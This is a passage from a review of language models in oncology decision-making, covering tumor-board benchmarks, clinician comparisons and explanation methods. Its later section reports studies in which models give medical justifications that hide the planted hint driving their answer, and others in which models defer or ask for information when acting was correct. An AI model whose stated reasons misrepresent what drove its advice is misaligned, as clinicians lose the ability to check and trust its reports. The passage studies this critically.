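Some systems divide the work among agents, which are usually copies of one language model with different instructions. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain tumors in which one agent organizes the patient's history and others cover scans, pathology, genetic markers, guidelines and treatment. Each must link its claims to a source. A critic agent looks for contradictions and outdated advice, and a safety check then releases, qualifies, defers or blocks each recommendation. A final agent writes the plan and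 gives the reasons for it. If all the agents run on the same model, they may share its mistakes.

### A benchmark of 2,005 decisions

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, a set of 2,005 questions. The models answered from the question alone, without searching.

Another language model helped write the 1,586 questions that came from NCCN guidelines. In 920 of them, the guideline allows several treatments at that point in the patient's care. In 348, the record lacks a fact needed for the decision, and in 69 the model must ask for evidence to decide between pathways. Another 136 require moving to a different section of the guideline, for example when a patient with breast cancer develops brain metastases. In 110, the model has to choose the right pathway at the start,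 and the remaining three have only one possible course.

The other 419 questions describe patients with colorectal cancer, mostly metastatic or recurrent, from published case reports. The reference answer is the treatment the patient received.

A fixed program scores the answers as correct, partial or incorrect, without using a language model. For guideline questions, it first checks whether the model chose correctly between acting and asking for more information. If asking was right, the program compares the facts the model requested with a reference list. If acting was right, it compares the wording of the proposed next step with the guideline's and requires an overlap of at least 0.35.

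For the colorectal cases, the program compares lists of drugs:

F1 = 2 × shared drugs / (drugs recommended + drugs in the reference answer)

A correct answer needs an F1 of at least 0.67, the right aim of treatment and no contraindicated drug. Suppose a patient received FOLFOX with bevacizumab, and the model recommends FOLFOX with cetuximab. The program treats FOLFOX, a drug combination, as one item, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 and the answer is only partly correct.

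The table shows the percentage of guideline questions each model answered correctly, overall and for four of the question types.

| Model | All | Several permitted treatments | Missing information | Move to another section | Choice of pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 24.1 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.5 | 47.8 | 16.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-5 | 32.2 | 45.9 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
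| Qwen 3.6-Plus | 31.8 | 45.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 18.1 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 12.9 | 14.0 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 40.7 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 15.8 | 21.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 10.0 |

All nine models missed the same 567 guideline questions (35.7%) and 278 colorectal questions (66.4%). Across both sets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 34.2% of the questions correctly, while 57.9% were answered correctly by at least one model. A hospital running all nine could reach 57.9% only if it knew which model was right on each question.

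GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose a treatment or pathway in 27% and 33% of questions, respectively, compared with 5% to 9% for the other seven models. They also more often acted when they should have asked for information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 made one of these errors in 20.6% of guideline questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other models.

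In 3.1% to 9.1% of questions, depending on the model, the correct next step appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final decision. Often the model listed the correct treatment among several and then asked for more information. In these cases, a clinician who read only the final decision would miss the correct next step.

### Did the models really fail these questions?

The colorectal result is weak evidence that the models recommend bad treatment. Doctors tend to publish reports of unusual cases, and patients who respond to standard treatment seldom appear in them. A model that recommended the guideline's treatment could therefore be marked wrong because the patient's doctor had tried something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but they treat matching the doctor's choice as a sign of expert judgment, and a single patient's outcome cannot confirm that it is.

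The guideline result is stronger, though the scorer may have rejected some correct answers. Models did worst on questions that required moving to another section of the guideline, where no model was right in 77.2% of cases, and on choosing a pathway (64.5%). The researchers conclude that models struggle to decide which pathway applies before they reason within it. That may be true, but the scorer compares wording on these questions. If the guideline's next step is "see central nervous system metastases" and a model writes "manage as brain metastases", the two mean much the same but share only one word. Every model was entirely wrong on nine questions, six of which the researchers themselves classify as having an "ambiguous routing target".

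Two oncologists checked the scorer on 225 questions and agreed with it in 228 of 245 usable judgments (93.1%). Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.939 for one oncologist and 0.790 for the other. Both could see the scorer's verdict when they gave their own, which may have raised agreement. According to the paper, two of its authors did the clinical review.

The oncologists endorsed all nine of the "incorrect" verdicts they reviewed, and the researchers take this as support for their finding that no model solved 42% of the questions. But 481 of the 845 unsolved questions had only partly correct answers. Each question had nine answers, and one correct answer was enough for it to count as solved. One of the oncologists would have raised 9% of the "partial" verdicts to "correct". If that rate held for these 481 questions, about 43 would become solved if the upgrades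 always covered all nine answers to a question, and about 275 if the upgrades were independent. The unsolved share would then be between 28% and 40%. The higher figure is more likely because most of the partial answers had very low content scores, although those scores come from the same matching rules as the verdicts.

Two other oncologists checked the reference answers to 80 unsolved questions without seeing any model's output. They agreed that the answer was wrong for only two, which is good evidence that the guideline questions have sound answers. However, only three of the 80 were colorectal cases, which make up a third of all the unsolved questions.

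The rate of early commitment also doesn't measure how often models recommend dangerous treatment. In the paper's count, the right response to 1,337 guideline questions (84%) was to ask for more information. These include all 920 questions with several permitted treatments, although the paper elsewhere describes these 920 as asking the model to choose the treatment that suits the patient. If the reference answer was to ask, a model that picked one of two acceptable regimens would count as unsafe. The benchmark also favors caution, since a program that always asked for more information would choose correctly between acting and asking 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best on both kinds of question about moving between pathways, where the right response was to act.

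No clinicians took the test, so nobody knows how many of the unsolved questions an oncologist would have answered correctly under the same scoring.

### Patients followed through their care

Each of the benchmark's questions covers a separate decision, but a patient's treatment depends on earlier steps. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records from two Chinese hospitals for 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, a cancer of the upper throat. They chose 941 decision points, from the first tests to follow-up, and gave the models only the information available at each point.

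The 30 models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash. They also included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, versions of Qwen, and five families of medical models: Baichuan-M2, Fleming-R1, HuatuoGPT-o1, HealthGPT-Pro and Lingshu.

Specialists wrote templates for 17,688 patient-specific criteria, such as whether a plan included chemotherapy alongside radiotherapy. A model's plan got 1 point for each criterion it met, half a point for each it partly met and nothing for each it omitted, and lost half a point for each it got wrong. A plan that met three of four criteria would score 75 out of 100 if it omitted the fourth and 62.5 if it got the fourth wrong.

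The table shows the best score for the quality of decisions at each stage of care. The last two columns show how often the 30 models together omitted a required decision or got it wrong.

| Stage of care | Best model | Score | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tests | GPT-5.1 | 96.7 | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-5.1 | 94.7 | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | Gemini 3.1 | 56.0 | 3.1% | 48.2% |
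| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | 94.3 | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.9 | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | GPT-5.1 | 82.0 | 30.4% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.1's treatment score is one of the most favorable results for a language model in oncology. It comes from real records, and the top three models ranked in the same order at both hospitals. But models staged the same cancers badly, and treatment depends on the stage. The researchers withheld staging conclusions only from earlier decision points, so the records for the treatment questions could include the stage doctors had determined. A system that had to work out the stage itself might choose treatments less well.

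In treatment plans, omissions were six times as common as errors. A clinician can notice a wrong drug by reading the plan, but can notice an omission only by knowing what the plan should include. Even good plans could break a safety requirement. For the median model, 37.6% of treatment answers failed at least one safety requirement.

The wording of the question also affected the models' scores. When the researchers asked only for an assessment and the next step, decision scores fell for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed checklist raised the scores of 28 models, but 28 also did worse at sticking to what the record supported, and 19 did worse on safety. A doctor who asks a short question may therefore get worse advice than the headline scores suggest.

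Another language model graded the answers. In a sample, it agreed with three clinicians on 80% of criteria, while agreement among the clinicians was 84%. The researchers deliberately added some less common situations, so the error rates do not estimate how often models would make mistakes in ordinary practice.

### Does it help to give the model the guideline?

The clearest evidence comes from a small study of endometrial cancer. In *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026), published by ASCO AI in Oncology, Emanuele Perrone, Giuseppe Parisi and colleagues in Rome tested three models on 35 invented patients who had already had surgery. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got the stage, risk group and treatment all correct in 65.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.6% and GPT-5.3 Instant in 2.9%.

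The scores were low partly because a correct treatment with the wrong cancer stage counted as only partly correct. But reviewers who did not know which model had written each answer also found major safety problems, such as likely overtreatment or undertreatment, in 22.9% of Gemini's answers, 48.6% of GPT's and 54.3% of Claude's.

The researchers then gave the models the full European guideline for the 12 cases that none of them had answered fully correctly. The number of cases with major safety problems fell from 8 to 0 for Gemini and from 10 to 4 for Claude, but stayed at 5 for GPT. Some of the improvement could be chance, since the researchers retested only cases the models had handled badly. They also did not check whether the guideline made any good answers worse. Still, Gemini's fall from 8 to 0 is hard to explain by chance alone, which suggests that tests without a guideline underestimate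 how well some models can do with one.

The rankings also differ between studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on the NCCN questions but had the most safety problems in endometrial cancer. A larger Gemini 3.1 model came last on the NCCN questions. A hospital could not use either ranking to choose a model for another cancer.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* also supports giving models guidelines, but with weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 with guidelines agreed with a tumor board more often than MedGemma, a medical model, did without them. Because the two models also differed in other ways, the comparison cannot show how much the guidelines contributed.

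### Does it help to divide the work?

Liu and colleagues report that, on 360 cases, their brain tumor system's recommended actions had an F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.612 for a single model answering alone. The system's rate of harmful recommendations was 3.9%, compared with 14.2% for the single model. When the researchers removed a decisive finding from the record, the system deferred its advice in 84.2% of cases and made harmful recommendations in 5.8%.

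These numbers deserve little weight. The paper never names the language model, so other researchers cannot repeat the test. It describes a version without the safety check twice, under different names and with different results. The F1 is either 0.741 or 0.776, and the rate of harmful recommendations is either 6.8% or 11.7%. The appendix still labels some of the main results "placeholder". All the authors work in engineering departments, although the test required clinical authors and expert raters.

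Other groups are trying similar designs, including one in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026). The software in *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) instead checks an existing recommendation and labels it as supported, unsupported, lacking information or in need of clinical review. The paper notes that MEREDITH, an earlier system that searched papers, trial registries and guidelines, was tested on only ten fictional cases.

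### Comparisons with oncologists

In two blinded studies, experts rated models' plans at least as highly as those of oncologists.

The larger study, *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared treatment plans from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 with those in the records of 213 patients with breast cancer at a hospital in Inner Mongolia. Three experienced oncologists rated each plan from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. DeepSeek's plans averaged 4.91, GPT-5's 4.65 and the hospital oncologists' 3.82. Both models' plans scored higher than the hospital oncologists' at every stage of cancer.

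The comparison favored the models in several ways. The patients entered the study between January 2022 and October 2024, but the reviewers applied guidelines from 2025, so an oncologist could lose points for not using evidence that did not yet exist. The reviewers also scored doses, supportive care and risk warnings. The prompt asked the models for doses and precautions, but the oncologists had written their plans during ordinary work. In stage IV disease, the oncologists also had to consider whether patients could afford the drugs.

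The models' input included the patient's "current treatment plan". If this was the oncologists' plan, the models could have started from it and improved it. DeepSeek's plan was at least 60% similar to the oncologists' in only 24% of cases, while the two models' plans were that similar to each other in 74%, so the models did not simply copy the oncologists' plan. The study is good evidence that these models can write a thorough plan that follows current guidelines, but weak evidence that they choose treatments better than oncologists with the same information and instructions.

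The second study tested GatorOnco, which Lyu and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model from Meta. They trained it further on medical text, including records from the University of Florida's health system, and on 316 colorectal cancer cases. The last stage of training rewarded the model for a specific regimen only if it had also chosen the right type of treatment.

Five oncologists then rated plans for 79 other patients, again without knowing who or what had written them. GatorOnco's plans and the oncologists' plans scored almost the same for correctness (4.09 and 4.11 out of 5) and safety (4.22 for both). GatorOnco's plans scored higher for completeness (3.91 against 3.52) and readability. The original Llama model, which lacked the extra training and guideline search, scored only 2.72 for safety. GatorOnco also did better than two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and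 MedGemma 27B, at identifying the treatments a patient could be offered.

This study's safety results are more convincing than the breast cancer study's because the reviewers rated safety separately. But the model's training cases, the test patients and the reviewers all came from the same health system, so GatorOnco may have learned local habits that its reviewers shared. A few plans could also be dangerous despite the average of 4.22.

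Other studies are less favorable. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* covers models from the DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families at several institutions. Clinicians gave the models' case summaries average ratings of 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5, but their treatment recommendations averaged only 2.0 to 3.6, so a model that summarizes a case well may still give poor treatment advice.

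*Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* found that one of two widely used models agreed substantially with a tumor board, while the other, more cautious model agreed less often. *Putting the I in AML* summarizes an older study by Schmutz and colleagues, which tested ChatGPT-4.0 on 20 cases from a board that uses genetic tests to choose treatments. The model proposed a median of three options per case, compared with one from the experts, but some of its suggestions had poor supporting evidence.

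*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a study in which a working tumor board used two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on local computers for 17 real patients. The board made its decision before it saw the models' advice and could change the decision afterward.

A model helped one of the 17 patients by pointing out a follow-up examination that nobody had done. With so few patients, the true rate of such help could be anywhere from 0% to 29%. Gemma-3-12b agreed with the board about whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases, but named the same first treatment in only 6. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 10 and 7.

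### Newer models

Every GPT, Claude and Gemini model named here had a successor by October 2026, as did DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-5 and Llama 3.1. The successors may well do better, since language models have improved quickly on many other tasks.

Newer models do not always recommend cancer treatment better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 15.8% of the NCCN questions correctly, compared with 23.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its answers included requests for more evidence on only 4 questions, down from 155. GLM-5.1 showed no statistically significant improvement over GLM-5. In nasopharyngeal cancer, GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly below the older GPT-5.1 at both hospitals. A hospital that has tested one version therefore needs to test the next before switching to it.

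### How much do clinicians use them?

Clinicians already ask language models about cancer. Medscape, a medical information company, analyzed a sample of questions to its own AI tool from nine countries and found that cancer was the most-searched disease area in each. The company has an interest in showing demand for its product. Its ranking does not show what share of oncologists use such tools, or separate requests for a treatment recommendation from questions about diagnosis or drug doses.

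Li and colleagues report that many hospitals in China have piloted DeepSeek in clinical care, management and research, but they don't say how many hospitals or treatment decisions were involved. Using the model to draft notes carries different risks from having oncologists ask it to choose a drug.

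## What do the explanations consist of, and do they show what drove the advice?

Programs produce explanations in several ways, and each kind can mislead a doctor differently. Few researchers have tested explanations of cancer treatment advice directly, so most of the evidence comes from diagnosis, exam questions and other branches of medicine.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each patient characteristic a share of the model's output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the method oncology researchers use most, according to *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, adapting the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members based on what each contributes.

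The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a group of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when the program adds feature i to S. The sum covers every such group, and the first bracket weights each one by how often exactly the features in S would come before i if the program added all the features in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction from adding feature i, taken over all orders.

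Suppose the invented breast cancer patient's model uses three features. The average predicted risk of recurrence is 20%. The model predicts 26% when given only her lymph node involvement, and 23% when given only her tumor's grade. When given both, it predicts 33%, because in this model a high grade raises the predicted risk more when a node is involved. Adding her age lowers each of these predictions by 3 percentage points.

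The node adds 6 points if it comes before grade and 10 points if it comes after. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so the node's Shapley value is 8. Grade adds 3 or 7 points, which gives it a value of 5. The full account of her risk is:

20% + 8 (node) + 5 (grade) − 3 (age) = 30%

Her doctor can use this to check the record. If the pathologist found no cancer in her nodes, the 8 points would reveal a data error.

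These numbers explain why her predicted risk without chemotherapy is 30% and not 20%, but they give no information about the 4-point benefit of chemotherapy, on which her decision depends. They would be the same if the model predicted that chemotherapy would lower her risk to 26%, leave it at 30% or raise it to 34%.

Developers could explain the benefit by calculating Shapley values for both predictions and subtracting one set from the other. The table uses invented figures for the prediction with chemotherapy.

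| | Risk without chemotherapy | Risk with chemotherapy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Involved node | +8 | +7 | +1 |
| Grade | +5 | +4 | +1 |
| Age | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| This patient | 30 | 26 | 4 |

The last column addresses the right question but still describes only the model. If confounding by indication has distorted the model's estimate of the benefit, SHAP will accurately break down a wrong estimate. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* includes a similar warning that SHAP values are properties of the fitted model and do not identify causal effects.

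The units can also confuse readers. In the endometrial cancer study, the SHAP values are in log-odds, a scale many models use for their calculations. On that scale, the invented patient's values might appear as +0.43, +0.27 and −0.16. They add up to 0.54, which is the difference between 20% and 30% in log-odds, but a doctor could easily misread +0.43 as 43 percentage points.

A related method, LIME, makes small changes to one patient's data and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Ladbury and colleagues describe a study of ten-year survival in breast cancer in which LIME and SHAP agreed in 95.4% of comparisons. This is mildly reassuring, although two methods can agree and still both misrepresent how the model reached its predictions.

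### What happens when features overlap

Many medical measurements rise and fall together, and a model can often rely on any of them and predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows this with a public set of measurements of cell nuclei from breast masses. It compares 50 models trained on the same task, with only the random numbers used in training changed. Perimeter and area, which had a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the SHAP ranking in 48% of pairs of models, close to the 50% expected if their order were random.

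Rankings became unstable when two features were both closely correlated and about equally important. Two other features had a correlation of 0.82 but changed places in only 2% of pairs, because one was clearly more important.

If a hospital retrains its model, a doctor might therefore see area at the top of the list one month and perimeter the next, for the same patient and with nearly the same prediction. Each list could be faithful to the model that produced it, but the lists would mislead a doctor who took them as evidence about the disease.

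Overlap also complicates the calculation itself. To find v(S), the program needs values for the features it treats as unknown. It can infer them from the known ones, but *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that information about one correlated feature then changes the expected values of the others, which alters how SHAP divides the credit. Suppose a model uses only area, and area can be calculated exactly from perimeter. Knowing the perimeter then changes the prediction as much as knowing the area does, so SHAP gives each half the credit, although the model never used perimeter. The program can instead fill in the unknown features at random, but it will then run the model on nuclei that cannot exist, such as ones with a tiny perimeter and a huge area.

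How much this matters in practice varies. In *UbiQTree*, a study of a survival model, tumor size, age and the number of nodes examined contributed most to the predictions and had the least stable SHAP values. The correlation between importance and instability was 0.79. But large values tend to vary more than small ones, so this does not prove the ranking was unreliable. In *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts*, the ranking hardly changed over 30 resamples of the data. That ranking was an average over many patients, and the values for one patient can be less stable.

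*Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends grouping correlated features and reporting a range for each value. If the invented patient's display showed "node: +8, range 2 to 14", her doctor would know not to put much weight on the difference between the values for node and grade.

### Image heat maps

For a scan or biopsy slide, a program can color the regions that most affected the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for neural networks that detect patterns in an image, measures how strongly the output would respond to each pattern and colors the places where the influential ones appear. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how much the output changes.

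In their master's thesis, *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Tomasson and Westerkull (2026) applied Grad-CAM, occlusion and a third method to a network that predicted survival from scans of lymphoma patients. They also explained models that used clinical variables, and concluded that different methods highlighted inconsistent patterns. If two maps of the same scan and prediction differ, the choice of method causes the difference, and a doctor who sees only one map cannot notice the difference.

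A map can reveal a crude shortcut, for example if the color falls on a label in the corner of the scan. It is much less informative when the color falls on the tumor, because the doctor cannot tell whether the network responded to the tumor's size, brightness or texture. Color on the tumor looks reassuring even if the prediction is wrong, and it doesn't show whether a drug would help.

One test of such maps requires no medical knowledge. Researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map looks much the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this test and found that some popular methods failed it. Their maps mostly traced the edges of objects, and such a map can look medically sensible because organs and tumors have edges. Grad-CAM passed, but passing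 shows only that a map depends in some way on what the network learned.

### Similar past patients

Some systems show earlier patients who resemble the current one, with their treatments and outcomes. These cases faithfully explain the prediction if it came from a nearest-neighbor model, which finds the most similar records and bases its prediction on their outcomes. But if a neural network made the prediction and another program searched for similar patients afterward, the cases may have had nothing to do with the prediction, as with the papers that Watson for Oncology attached to its advice.

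Doctors are used to thinking about cases, and they can spot differences that the program did not account for. An oncologist might notice that several of the "similar" patients had heart disease and so could not have taken the usual drugs. But she cannot see important differences that nobody recorded.

Small groups of similar patients also give imprecise estimates. If 6 of 20 similar patients had a recurrence, the estimated risk is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 54%. A 4-point benefit is far too small to detect in such a group. Even with thousands of similar patients, comparing those who had chemotherapy with those who did not would be subject to confounding by indication.

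### Models simple enough to read

A doctor can read some models directly. Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, trained several models to identify cancer in breast masses from nine features of the cells, each scored from 1 to 10. One was a linear model with a single weight for each feature. The weight for cell division was 0.70, so each extra point roughly doubled the predicted odds of cancer if the other scores stayed the same. A doctor could reproduce this model's result with a calculator and would not need a separate explanation, which might misrepresent the model.

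Readable models can also be misinterpreted. In the formula, cell size and cell shape had weights of 0.19 and 0.23, but these features tend to rise together, so training could have divided the weight between them differently with little effect on the predictions. The weights therefore don't establish that shape matters more than size in breast cancer.

A decision tree like Oncoguide's is also readable. If a board disagrees with the advice, it can find the branch that doesn't suit the patient, perhaps because the guideline doesn't account for her kidney disease. Of the explanations described here, this comes closest to what a clinician needs to check treatment advice.

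Models become harder to read as they grow. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts arm lymphedema, a chronic swelling, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model has 301 rules, each a list of numerical conditions, and several can apply to the same patient. The researchers thought that doctors might not fully understand the rules, even though AI specialists call such models explainable. They grouped the inputs into factors such as body mass index and radiotherapy technique, and scored each factor mainly by how widely it appeared in the rules that applied. Body mass index scored highest, which fits what doctors know about lymphedema. The summary is easier to read than the rules but less exact, because a factor can appear in many rules without changing the result.

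### Cited literature

Citations seem the easiest explanation to check because doctors can open a reference and read it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. Citing the RxPONDER trial in favor of chemotherapy for the invented patient would fail on the third question, because she is past menopause.

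The sources that language models cite often do not fully support their answers. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues (a different team from the reviewers of tumor board systems), covered medical answers from seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), the audit found that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are worse because a response counts as fully supported only if every statement in it is. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported.

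*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. A checking program found support on the cited pages for 47.1% of 12,175 statements. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. A statement can be true even if the cited page does not support it, so these figures are not error rates. But a reader who followed the links often couldn't confirm the statements.

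Exact quotations could make checking quicker. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models sections of guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them 222 questions. The models had to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked whether each quotation was genuine, and another language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. The researchers then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations. The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

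| Model | Genuine quotation | Quotation supports whole claim | After search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately, but its quotations usually covered only part of the claim. A sentence might name a drug, a dose and a type of patient, while the quotation confirmed only the drug. The guideline contained most of the missing support, so the claims were better supported than the quotations showed. None of the questions concerned cancer, and oncology claims often depend on more conditions, such as stage, biomarkers and earlier treatment, which a short quotation can easily leave out.

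Support from a cited source is some evidence that an answer is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians judged the sources cited by a system called CORA, mostly in answers to diagnostic questions. They rated 60.6% of the sources as supportive. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% when none did. A doctor therefore has reason to be more suspicious of an unsupported answer, but rejecting all of them would have discarded about 25 correct answers to avoid 13 wrong ones.

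*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that a model's answers can contain false statements even when the model is given documents to consult. It recommends splitting each answer into single claims and checking them one by one.

A citation may support a statement without being the source the model used. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarizes a study by Van Dort and Heuss (2026) that traced what happened inside a model that retrieves documents. The study found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the passage was the source of the statement. A language model can produce a claim from its training and then attach a suitable reference, much as Watson did.

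### A language model's written reasoning

A language model's reasons read like a colleague's account of a decision, but the model generates them the way it generates any other text, and they can be coherent without reflecting what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) steered models' answers with biasing features that the models never mentioned in their explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models made up justifications after the fact even for ordinary questions, at rates that varied widely between models.

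*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which describes both studies, points out that checking whether reasoning is correct and complete cannot show whether it caused the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change the input and see whether the output changes.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

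The other 90% of the steps may still have mattered. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may use two of them and still reach the right answer when either is missing. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps mattered. They also write that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Their claim compares two rates, and the rate of improvement is based on only the 8 to 14 questions that each model had originally answered wrongly.

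Their test with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a line to each question that said a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, and gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had changed. A user who states the answer outright may expect the model to follow, so the result is better evidence about the explanations than about how easily a subtler remark would mislead these models.

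Real cancer records contain many possible hints. A doctor may write in a referral letter that a patient is coming "for chemotherapy", and in the Inner Mongolia study of breast cancer plans, the models' input included the current treatment plan. If such a hint influenced the advice, the written reasons might not mention it.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi tested six other models on 150 exam questions. Each model listed concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Changes were less frequent when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). The researchers suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterward.

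Low confidence may be a simpler explanation for much of this difference. A model's answer changes more easily after any edit when its confidence is low, and models tend to have lower confidence when they are wrong. One of the six, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs with nothing changed, so some of the changes after a removal may be ordinary variation. The paper's worked example counts DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as concepts that drove the answer. The case as printed names neither, apart from the answer option "Low PTH", another term for hypoparathyroidism, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

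In the same study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. When the same model was asked again, its two answers shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from wording or from which of many valid reasons a model happens to list, rather than from models agreeing for different reasons. A doctor who asks twice may get the same advice with different reasons.

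### Changing a fact in a cancer case

Researchers can also alter one fact in a patient's record and see whether the advice and the stated reason change as they should. Suppose a language model recommends a HER2-targeted drug and gives the patient's positive HER2 result as its reason. If researchers change the result to negative and the model still recommends the drug, the advice did not depend on the stated reason. If another model's advice changes with the result but its explanation never mentions HER2, the explanation has left out a fact that affected the advice.

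*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) applied this idea to six models and 224 tumor board cases. Turk specified in advance how the advice should change. For instance, when HER2 went from positive to negative, a model got 1 point for dropping all HER2-targeted drugs, half a point for dropping some or only expressing doubt, and none for leaving them in. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six models, as percentages of the possible points.

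| Change to the record | Altered cases | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarker result reversed | 129 | 32.6 | 52.3 |
| Failure of an earlier treatment added | 269 | 58.2 | 86.8 |
| Biomarker results deleted | 80 | 22.5 | 40.6 |
| History of surgery added or removed | 306 | 3.9 | 17.2 |

The scores for surgery are hard to interpret because many of the altered records made no sense. The scores look alarming because whether a tumor is still in place affects almost everything about treatment, but in a sample checked by three medical raters, 29 of the 49 surgery cases struck at least one rater as incoherent. In some, Turk's program had inserted a curative operation into the record of a patient with metastatic cancer. In others, it had deleted the operation while later notes still described the patient as "post-op". A sensible doctor would treat that as a clerical error and leave the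 advice unchanged, but a model that did the same got no points.

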